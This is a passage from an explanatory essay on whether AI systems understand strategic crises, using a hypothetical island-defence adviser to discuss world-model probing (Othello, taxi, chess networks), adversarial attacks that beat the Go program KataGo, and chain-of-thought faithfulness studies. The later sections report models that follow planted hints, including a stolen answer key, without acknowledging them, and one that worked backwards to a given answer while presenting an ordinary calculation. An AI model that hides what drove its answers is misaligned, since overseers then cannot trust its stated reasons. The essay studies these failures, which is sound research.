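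One objection is that a world model could include abstract states, such as "641 is prime" or "the cabinet is deterred". Gupta and Pruthi reply that the theory would then explain too little. If researchers can add any state they like, they can describe every case of understanding as a world model, and no failure could count against the theory. The warning is fair, but researchers can avoid this problem by naming the abstract state in advance and testing for it as they would for the marker for "troops deter this neighbour". If they find no such state, or altering it doesn't change the advice, their claim about that system fails.

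Gupta and Pruthi don't claim that AI systems can't understand. They take another example from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that understanding a theory requires knowing which problem it was meant to solve. Someone can picture the electrons in Niels Bohr's 1913 atom jumping between fixed orbits, but they won't understand the theory unless they know that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. A military exercise is also meant to solve a problem. If the neighbour's leader ordered it to impress voters before an election, an adviser who knows every ship's position but doesn't know that purpose is missing the most important fact for the forecast.

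### The right history

Some philosophers add that a system's abilities or representations must have the right origin. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex through many sessions. A second Alex is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same state, but the system has never met her. Someone who thinks the system understands only the first Alex is judging its understanding by its history.

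This requirement matters for military systems that train on simulations. Suppose the island system has practised against a simulated neighbour whose leader happens to behave just like the real one. The system's advice could be excellent, but on a strict historical requirement it understands only the simulated leader. It needs some connection with the real leader before it can understand him.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the well-known argument that language models can't learn to understand language from form alone. They distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which is the relation between those marks and what a speaker intends to communicate. They define understanding as recovering that intention from the words, and argue that a system that learns only from form never receives the information it needs to do this.

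"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates its argument with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!" because that followed similar messages in the past. The reply makes sense to her because she supplies its meaning herself. But when a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

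Part of this argument is a prediction about behaviour, and that prediction has held up poorly. When Bender and Koller gave the bear request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it continued "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that later models often give plausible answers to questions such as how to build the catapult. But better answers don't settle whether the words mean anything to the system.

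Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's words can be about the world. The people who wrote the training text had dealt with the world, and their writing reflects it. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, but they can still refer to it because they learned the word from others in a chain that leads back to uranium. A language model could be another link in that kind of chain.

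A causal link isn't enough for representation, since smoke carries information about fire without representing it. Representations can also be wrong, and Coelho Mollo and Millière explain this through function. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood allowed earlier hearts to persist. Training also selects internal states for what they do. When developers reward factual accuracy, a state can persist because it tracks some fact, and it then malfunctions when it gets that fact wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on text alone could have the same effect in limited domains. Chen and colleagues add that software tools can give a system more direct contact with the world, and a live feed of naval reports would be an example.

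Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras or a robot body wouldn't solve the problem by themselves, because an image inside a machine is another representation that needs a link to the world. They also don't claim that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such a link achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. A reasonable answer is that it determines what the words are about. When a recruit talks about deterrence, for example, his sentences are about deterrence even if he understood nothing in his first lecture.

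Some parts of the island memorandum meet the historical requirement better than others. The system's words about landing craft draw on a long history of human writing, and its words about this month's exercise draw on the naval reports. Its claims about the leader's secret intentions are harder to defend. Developers had no answers to score such claims against, so training could hardly have selected states for tracking those intentions.

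Bender and Koller's definition of understanding also applies well to threats. When the leader promises to answer any garrison with a landing, anyone who knows the language can tell what the sentence means. An adviser has to work out what the leader intends by saying it, which might be to warn the government or to please his own supporters.

### Experience, fear and stakes

On some accounts, understanding requires conscious experience, at least for certain subjects. Chen and colleagues cite Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter can define the word, but she hasn't had the experience. By this standard, a system that feels nothing could forecast every move the neighbour makes and still not understand what the cabinet fears or what the islanders might suffer.

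A weaker form of the requirement is that experience is needed only for a better understanding. For example, someone may know that the Sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth and understand it better after seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. The experience might be part of the improved understanding, or it might only have helped the person build a better mental picture. Chen and colleagues think the second explanation is plausible even for love. If it is right, a system that acquired an equally good representation another way wouldn't need the experience.

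The stronger requirement has some appeal in strategy because strategy deals with people in danger. Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London, said on a Carnegie Council podcast (2021) that strategy raises questions that are hard for machines, such as "How hard will you fight to hold what you already have?" He thought that answering them takes imagination and empathy, and that machines with motivations of their own were a very long way off. He also admired the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz for recognising that emotion and the unconscious influence a commander's decisions. A Morning Star review of his book *I, Warbot* reports that he regards so-called intelligent systems as powerful calculators that don't deserve the word "understanding".

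These points support an argument from embodiment. Deterrence works largely by making someone afraid of what will happen if they act. People judge how frightened others are partly by imagining themselves in the same position, which they can do because they have bodies that can be hurt and things to lose. A machine has neither, so it can't understand deterrence the way people do.

The opposing view is that an adviser needs only to predict fear in others. Memoirs, cabinet minutes and histories of past crises record how fear affects behaviour, and a system can learn those patterns without feeling afraid. A psychiatrist who has never had a panic attack can still know what is likely to bring one on. Scholars also study emotion from the outside, and *The role of emotions in military strategy* (2022) reports that some have brought this research into the study of deterrence. Personal experience can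 also mislead. A minister who would back down if he were frightened may expect a neighbouring country's leader to do the same, even though that leader fears looking weak more than he fears war.

For forecasting, the opposing view seems stronger. The argument from embodiment describes how people come to understand fear, but doesn't show that this is the only way to understand it. It does identify a possible weakness in AI systems. If a leader faces a threat that nobody has faced before, a human adviser can still imagine being in the leader's place, while the system has to extend patterns from cases that may not fit. Whether it can do this well has to be tested. Payne was speaking a year before the release of ChatGPT, so his remarks about what is difficult for machines are not good evidence about current models. But good forecasts won't persuade anyone who thinks that understanding fear includes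 knowing how it feels.

Having something at stake gives an adviser a reason to be careful, but it doesn't mean she understands more. A foreign consultant with nothing to lose might see the neighbour's position more clearly than the island's mayor, whose fear of invasion could make every military exercise look like an invasion.

Strategy is also unusual because the adviser can become part of the situation. Payne described a war game run by the research organisation RAND in which human players imagined that both sides had autonomous systems at the strategic level. As he remembered it, the players escalated quickly because each side assumed the other had left more to its machines and felt pressure to act first. He cautioned that real crises might go differently. Still, an adviser that fully understood the island crisis would have to consider how the neighbour might react to learning that a machine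 was advising the government.

### Which requirements can a test settle?

Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether a system understands anxiety. One has decoded its internal activity, another has measured its performance, a third has studied its history, and a fourth wants to know whether it feels anything. They will talk past one another until they say which account of understanding they hold. The same could happen to people who disagree about whether a system understands deterrence.

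| Requirement | What would meet it on the island | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Correct changes of advice when relevant facts change | Tests, for the kinds of change they cover |
| Internal model | A representation of how a landing depends on the garrison, which the system uses in its advice | Decoding and intervention, so far only in part |
| History | A suitable causal link to this neighbour and this crisis | Records of training and data sources |
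| Experience | Feeling something relevant, such as fear | No present test |

Tests of ability work best when the facts and values supplied determine the answer. They determine the threshold, but not whether this leader would back down. So even if understanding is nothing more than ability, correct answers about thresholds are weak evidence that a system can forecast the leader's response.

The government can't reliably infer a system's history from its answers, since two systems with different histories could write the same memorandum. It would have to inspect the sources of the reports and the training data, if the developer discloses it.

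Researchers can't tell whether the system experiences anything, because they have no widely accepted theory of experience or way to measure it. Asking the system whether it is afraid of war wouldn't help. It learned to write from people who were afraid of war, so it could give the same answer whether or not it felt anything.

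## Do AI systems form an internal model of the situation?

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can record all of this internal activity while the network runs. If the system has the world model that a model-based account of understanding requires, some pattern in those numbers should correspond to each important fact about the situation.

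The search has two steps. First, researchers train a probe to detect what the model represents. In the island case, they could show the model thousands of reports, half of which say that the landing craft have troops aboard, and train the probe to distinguish the two kinds using only the model's internal activity. Second, they intervene on that activity. They leave the report unchanged, alter the activity so that the probe reads "empty" instead of "loaded", and check whether the model writes what it would have written about empty craft.

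A successful probe proves little without the second step. The model's activity contains traces of the report's words, so a powerful enough probe may work out the answer from them even if the model never did. A model can also carry information that it doesn't use.

### The Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues took both steps in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), using a small network that predicted moves in the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and every move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can recolour discs in several directions, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

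The network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of the possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

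The best probe misread the state of a square 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe, trained on a network with random connections, misread it about 26% of the time, and always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. A probe can therefore extract a lot about the board from a network that has learned nothing, because even random connections preserve some trace of the moves. The drop from 26% to 1.7%, rather than the high accuracy alone, is the evidence that training produced a representation of the board.

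Li and colleagues then altered the network's activity for 1,000 positions so that the probe read one square differently, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both missing and extra moves, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the alteration reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network can't have learned the right answers for those boards from its training games, so this is strong evidence that it used the representation to choose moves.

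The first successful probes were small neural networks, which left some suspicion that they were working out part of the board themselves instead of reading it from the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this suspicion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that a much simpler probe could read the board if it was trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". They could also control the model's predictions by adding and subtracting simple patterns. Li and colleagues had tried simple probes for black and white discs and got error rates above 20%. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong description of the facts. For example, someone who probes an island adviser for "aggressive neighbour" might find nothing, although the adviser tracks how much the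 neighbour's leader would lose by backing down.

### The taxi network

A network can also predict moves well without much of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

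The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Networks learned from lists of turns between a starting point and a destination, some from shortest routes and others from random ones. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. A probe could usually identify which intersection a route had reached.

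Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated the same place in the same way. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. The networks often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-route network's journeys, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Random errors alone didn't explain this, because a map drawn from correct journeys with random errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan.

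Random detours also made the shortest-route network much less reliable. It produced valid journeys 99% of the time without detours, 69% of the time when detours replaced 1% of its turns, and 8% when they replaced 10%. Vafa and colleagues concluded that all the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

This conclusion now looks wrong for one of those networks. In a September 2026 preprint, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found an accurate map inside the network that had trained on random routes. They "teleported" the taxi by replacing the pattern for its current intersection with the pattern for another one. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. It did so in only 8% of scenes when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection.

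The network made mistakes because it misidentified the taxi's location. It stores 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns, so activity for one intersection weakly activates others. On familiar journeys, the signal for the true position is stronger than the rest. That signal weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. This condition occurred in 0.1% of training steps but 5.4% of steps in the test that produced the strange map. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest, and the network outputs a turn that would be legal there. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after each move, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

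The networks that learned from shortest routes are a different matter, as the results of the two papers show together:

| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted turns that are legal on ordinary journeys | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Valid journeys when random detours replace three-quarters of turns | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections that researchers could read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |
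| Streets that a probe recovered | 23.5% | 89.2% |

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion probably holds for the shortest-route network. Their practical warning applies to both networks, since a government that receives bad advice gains little from learning that the model understood the situation in general but was wrong about its current state. But the cause of the error affects how to fix it. A model that lacks an accurate picture of the neighbour's navy needs better training, whereas one that has the picture but mistakes the second week of the exercise for the fourth might only need someone to restate the date.

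Beckmann and colleagues also found a separate pattern that represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. An adviser could likewise have an accurate picture of what each side can do but a poor sense of which actions would serve the government's aims.

The difference between training on shortest routes and training on random ones also matters for strategy. Shortest routes show only sensible choices, while random routes also show where bad turns lead. Vafa and colleagues found the same with Othello, where a network trained on championship games did much worse on their tests than one trained on random games. Histories of crises are more like the championship games, because they record what leaders chose and what followed, and historians can only speculate about the options leaders rejected. A model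 trained on these histories may therefore have learned little about what happens after an unusual move, although fiction, war games and scholarly argument provide some of that information.

### Looking ahead in chess, and a blind spot in Go

Strategy requires anticipating the opponent's next moves as well as tracking the present position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for such anticipation in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open chess program, without the search procedure that normally tries out moves for it. In the test positions, the network's choice of move depended unusually strongly on its activity at squares that mattered only for later moves. A simple probe could also identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy when the network favored a single line. This is good evidence that the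 network takes future moves into account, at least over short sequences in which one line is clearly best.

Some of what such programs learn is new to people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, for patterns that distinguished its chosen lines from inferior ones. They kept patterns that another network could learn from examples and that were uncommon in human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions. The group was very small and practice may have helped, but the result suggests that the patterns were general enough for people to learn from examples and apply to new positions.

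Programs that play Go provide the strongest reason for caution. Players place black and white stones on a grid and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group is "alive" if the opponent can't capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points that the opponent can't fill at once. The rule is the same for groups of any shape.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. Its main strategy was to let KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then encircle the surrounding stones. KataGo treated its ring of stones as safe until it was too late to save it. The strategy also worked against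 other leading programs, and a human expert could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

KataGo's earlier record didn't reveal this weakness because large rings seldom occur in games between strong players. A program that understood the rule for when stones are alive would apply it to a ring as well as to any other shape, so KataGo must have relied on something that agreed with the rule in the positions it usually met but not in this one. Its win rate measured how well it played against ordinary opponents, and a hostile opponent can steer the game into different positions.

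Strong human players also overlook things, so one blunder doesn't prove a lack of understanding. But a person who lost a large group this way would soon start watching for it, whereas KataGo kept making the same mistake. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against this weakness: training on hand-built positions that showed the problem, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the successful new attacks were variants of the encircling strategy.

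A neighbour that wants the island has good reason to look for the equivalent of the ring, such as many harmless signals sent in an order that the system consistently misreads. If the neighbour can get a copy of the system, or a closely related one, it can practise in private.

### What language models have learned

Language models are trained on text about almost everything, so researchers can't compare their internal activity with a complete game board and have to study one concept or skill at a time. Beckmann and Queloz organise the results under their three levels of understanding: of concepts, of the state of the world and of principles.

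Their main example of a concept is a pattern of activity that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The pattern became active when text in any of several languages, or a picture, concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, and its strongest activity was only for the bridge itself. When the researchers raised the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what physical form it had, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the pattern influenced what the model wrote. A similar pattern for "amphibious landing" wouldn't contain any information about when landings succeed.

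A model can store a fixed fact about the world, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, in the connections it formed during training, but it has to build a representation of this week's ship movements as it reads about them. Beckmann and Queloz treat the Othello network as evidence that networks can build such representations.

As evidence that networks can learn principles, some researchers cite grokking, in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples later starts to solve new ones. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to do addition that wraps around to zero after 112, so that 55 + 71 makes 13. The network soon answered every training example correctly but failed on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

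The researchers found that the network had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle and to add the rotations. It did this on several circles at once, and only the correct answer scored well on all of them. The researchers disabled parts of the network at different stages of training and showed that this method developed gradually alongside the memorised answers. A training penalty on large connection strengths then removed the memorised answers, because the general method needed smaller connection strengths.

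Here a network clearly replaced memorised cases with a rule, but the network was tiny and had a single task, plenty of correct answers and a penalty that favoured simple solutions. Deterrence has no such answers, because historians still disagree about why particular threats worked, so there is less reason to expect a language model to arrive at a true general rule about it.

### Rules and shortcuts in the same model

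A large model can also keep its shortcuts after learning something better. Beckmann and Queloz call the result a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which work in parallel and jointly determine the output. To add 36 and 59, a version of Claude 3.5 used one mechanism that placed the sum at about 92 and others that worked out its final digits, which together gave 95. To name Michael Jordan's sport, it used one mechanism that responded to words such as "plays" and promoted sports in general, and another that responded to his name and promoted basketball. The Othello network also had crude rules alongside its representation of the board, including one that favoured certain squares late in the game. It seemed to rely less on that representation in the last few moves, perhaps because simple rules were good enough by then.

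Shortcuts can also override a sound mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion follows from two premises. The models had a mechanism that handled the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms responded to how plausible the content was. As a result, the models were less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, for example when they classed apples as institutions.

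A model advising the island's government might fail in the same way. Suppose it contains a good general rule that a garrison deters only if the neighbour's leader can back down without losing too much. According to the report, he can't, so the rule counts against sending troops. But if the phrase "weakness invites aggression" is common enough in the training text, a cruder mechanism could still push the model towards recommending them. Researchers could then correctly identify the good rule inside the model, but the government would still get bad advice.

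Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success can't show whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or on many shallow rules. They think this removes the usual basis for trusting someone who understands a subject. As they acknowledge, people use shortcuts too, but people also try to replace them with simpler explanations that cover more cases. The argument is a persuasive reason not to infer understanding from a good record alone. It doesn't show that shortcuts are always unreliable, since the mixture of methods for adding 36 and 59 gave the right answer.

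A government therefore has to ask which mechanism produced each recommendation, and that is harder to establish than whether the model contains a good mechanism. Evidence from other prompts helps only if the same mechanism produced those answers. It may be possible to separate the two kinds of mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 study by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who identified the parts of a model that matter for many different inputs and the parts that matter for only a few. When they removed the parts that matter for only a few, the model recited much less memorised text and answered fewer factual questions without a source, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

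### Probable, improbable and impossible events

A strategic adviser also has to distinguish what is likely from what is merely possible. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this distinction inside language models. Brown University announced the study in *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* before a conference in April 2026. The study used four categories: chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible and with yesterday inconceivable. Neither of the last two can happen, and Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) had found in *Shades of Zero* that people rate both as having almost no chance of happening but can still tell them apart.

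Lepori and colleagues gave the models pairs of sentences from different categories, such as one describing an improbable event and one describing an impossible event. They recorded the internal activity at the final full stop of each sentence and subtracted one record from the other. Averaging these differences over many pairs gave a direction in the activity that separated the two categories. They then tested whether such directions could sort new sentences from other collections. Some were deliberately difficult because they used the same words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

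In models with at least 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the directions sorted sentences at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence. Results for smaller models were much less clear. Brown University reports about 85% accuracy even for the most similar categories, such as improbable and impossible. The distinction between those two was also the last to develop during training.

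The directions also reflected how much people disagree. The table shows three examples from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. The middle column gives an estimate based on the internal directions, and the right-hand column gives one based on sentence probability.

| Someone is about to stay awake for... | People who called it possible | Estimate from internal directions | Estimate from sentence probability |
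|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

So a model's internal activity can contain a better judgement than its word probabilities reflect. But there is little evidence that models use these directions. Most of the study consists of reading the activity, and Lepori and colleagues call their attempts to steer the models' writing with the directions preliminary. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, so the results may understate what current systems represent.

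The study is also only loosely related to strategy. Everyone agrees that the neighbour could land on the island, but the government needs to know whether the chance is above or below 20%, and a sense of what is physically possible isn't enough to estimate that. Matching human judgement may not help either, because a surprise attack succeeds when its victims consider it improbable. A model that has learned what most people think is unlikely may also rate that attack as improbable.

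### From closed games to a crisis

These experiments are possible because Othello, chess and the Manhattan map each have a definite state that the researchers know and that each move changes in a known way. The researchers can therefore tell whether a probe is right and what an altered network should do next. Beckmann and colleagues leave open what further abilities a network would need in a more complex world, and Vafa and colleagues say their main limitation is that they studied only closed systems like these.

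In the island case, the methods still work for facts that the report states. Researchers can write thousands of invented reports that vary which ships have loaded troops, then check whether the model tracks and uses this information. They can do the same with explicit or withdrawn threats. These tests would show whether the model had followed the report, which is useful to know before relying on its conclusion.

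The neighbour's intentions are harder to detect with a probe. Researchers could train one on past crises in which the intention later became clear, but there are few such cases, and the probe might learn to recognise famous crises instead. A good adviser on the island must also keep several of the neighbour's possible plans in mind and give each a weight, as Ataraxos does with the hidden pieces in Stratego, whereas in Othello there is only one correct board to represent. A probe that finds a single "intention" in a language model may therefore have found only the plan to which the model currently gives the most weight.

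A model's reasoning is also harder to check when people disagree about the aim. Beckmann and colleagues could check the taxi network's compass against the destination it received at the start of every journey. When ministers disagree about what the island is worth, researchers have no agreed aim to check the model against. They might still discover which aim the model is pursuing, but ministers would have to decide whether they share it.

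The failures probably carry over to crises better than the successes do. An accurate map of Manhattan doesn't make it much more likely that a language model has an accurate picture of a foreign cabinet. But the taxi network lost its place in conditions that training had rarely covered, and KataGo misjudged a shape that strong opponents seldom produced, although both had fixed rules and vast numbers of examples. A crisis has neither, and its most dangerous moments are likely to be those that least resemble the training text.

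## Do the reasons a system states explain its recommendation?

Few governments will be able to examine the internal activity of the model that advises them, but any of them can read the reasons it gives. The island memorandum gives three reasons for sending a garrison, and a model that writes a chain of thought may produce several pages of reasoning before it lists such reasons. This text explains the recommendation only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the factors that produced the answer.

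A text is faithful only if the steps it states made a difference to the answer and it leaves out no decisive factor. Suppose the memorandum cites loaded landing craft, but the model would have recommended a garrison even if the craft were empty. Then the stated reason made no difference. Or suppose the craft did matter, but the model would have advised against a garrison if the request hadn't mentioned that the minister wants one. If the memorandum doesn't mention the minister's wish, it leaves out a decisive factor, even if everything it states is true.

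Faithfulness is different from soundness, because a good argument for the garrison may have played no part in producing the recommendation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, include soundness in their requirements for a faithful explanation, but they also accept that a model can reason badly and report its reasoning accurately. Keeping the two separate seems clearer. A memorandum that read "Reinforce, because the minister wants to" could be faithful even though its argument is bad. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, use the word differently. They call reasoning faithful when its steps are correct and follow from one another, which is close to what most people mean by sound.

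If officers can check every premise, they can accept a sound argument whatever produced it. The faithfulness of the stated reasons matters for the parts they can't check, such as the forecast of what the neighbour's cabinet will do. For those parts, officers rely on the system's judgement, and the stated reasons are useful mainly for showing what that judgement depends on. If that judgement depended on the minister's preference, the recommendation is not evidence about the neighbour.

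### Planting a hint

A staff can look for omitted factors by adding a known one and checking whether the model mentions it in its reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff has 400 short crisis cases with four options each. It runs every case once and records the model's choice. It then adds a sentence to each case, telling the model that the chief of staff prefers one of the options it didn't choose, and runs every case again. In 100 cases the model switches to the chief's option, and in 40 of those it mentions the chief in its reasoning. The faithfulness rate is therefore 40%. In the other 60 cases, the model argues for the chief's option as if it had reached that choice independently.

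Some of the 100 switches may have nothing to do with the chief, because sampling alone can change an answer. If the staff repeat the original cases without a hint and 10 answers move to the same options, about 10 of the 100 switches were probably chance. If none of those 10 explanations mentioned the chief, the share of switches that the model attributes to him would be 40 out of 90, or 44%. This rate also doesn't measure how often the hint changes the answer. A model that follows the chief in four cases and mentions him in one has a lower rate (25%), but it misleads the staff 3 times instead of 60.

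In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested a subtler cue by reordering the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the ordering. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave two reasoning models explicit hints. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

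Researchers added "the answer is 4" to a trigonometry problem, and the model wrote out what looked like an ordinary calculation ending in 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open models, with 498 exam questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Five kinds of hint were written sentences or tags. In 29,880 runs with one of these, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, or about a third of the time. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint. It did in 69.7% of them, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second scoring method gave a higher overall figure:

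| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
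| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The second method first searches for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counts any match as an acknowledgement. It sends only the remaining texts to a panel of three other models. Claude instead judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A text that mentions the professor in passing and then makes an independent case for his answer would count as an acknowledgement in the phrase search, but Claude might not count it. This difference probably explains much of the gap in the professor row.

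Some models ranked very differently under the two methods, although Young reports that the rankings were stable overall. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 on the second method, with 98.9%, but seventh according to Claude, with 68.3%. Young also got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen's figure, and suggests that his more explicitly worded hints are part of the reason. A government therefore can't treat a published faithfulness rate as a fixed property of a model.

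On Claude's count, the models were least open about the two hints that exert social pressure, an expert's opinion and their own earlier answer. Military staffs routinely supply both. A request may reveal what the general thinks, and a follow-up request often contains the model's last recommendation. Unlike the professor's wrong answers in the test, the general's opinion may be good evidence, so a model that gives it some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake. But if the memorandum doesn't mention his opinion's influence, the general will see his own view come back as apparently independent support, and the government will count one judgement twice.

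Young also used a rough keyword search to compare the chains of thought with the final answers, and found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, although a short answer to a multiple-choice question may have little room to mention a hint. In either case, a minister who receives only the finished memorandum will miss most of what the chain of thought would have revealed.

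Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, because reasoning can reflect a hint without mentioning it. Barez and colleagues point out that a high rate of mentioning hints doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning affected the answer. Researchers have to alter the reasoning itself to test that.

### Changing the written reasoning

An intervention test changes the chain of thought but not the question, then checks whether the answer changes. Researchers can cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it or insert an error. If a model gives the same answer after reading half its reasoning, the other half probably wasn't needed. If a paraphrase changes the answer, something other than the meaning of the words must have mattered. An inserted error should change the answer if the model was relying on that step. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried all three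 on Claude models in 2023 and found that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied a great deal between tasks.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied why the effect of a model's stated steps on its answer varies. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In the island case, a step might say that 40 landing craft carrying 100 soldiers each can land 4,000 troops, and the error could be to change that total to 400. The model might continue to use 4,000, notice the mistake and correct it, or accept 400 and conclude that the neighbour can't take the island. Only the last outcome would show that the altered step determined the answer.

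The model they studied most, Gemma 2 9B, followed the planted error more often on the kinds of question it found harder:

| Type of question | Correct without interference | Followed the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exams in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kinds of error also differed between these sets, so Jia and Mu ran further tests that kept the kind of error the same. Changing a number misled the model 3.9% of the time in school mathematics but 64.5% of the time in a set of harder arithmetic problems. Among exam subjects, which all had the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a set called global facts. Difficulty therefore seems to be the main cause. The exact figures are less certain, because two people who labelled a random sample by hand found that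 the model had followed the error in 24% of the difficult puzzles, while the automatic labels gave 44%. Even 24% was more than in the exams (15%) or school mathematics (none).

Jia and Mu argue that these results make it difficult to monitor a model through its reasoning. On easy questions, the written reasoning has little effect on the answer and so reveals little about it. On hard questions, an error in the reasoning affects the answer before anyone can intervene. This second problem is serious for a system that acts as soon as it finishes writing. A staff that reads the memorandum before deciding can still find the error, and has good reason to look for one, because errors in the reasoning are more likely to affect the conclusion when the question is hard.

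The island crisis is presumably a hard question, which suggests that the model's written reasoning would affect its recommendation. But Jia and Mu measure difficulty by how often the model is right, and nobody has that figure for crises. They also tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the same question may be easy for a larger model.

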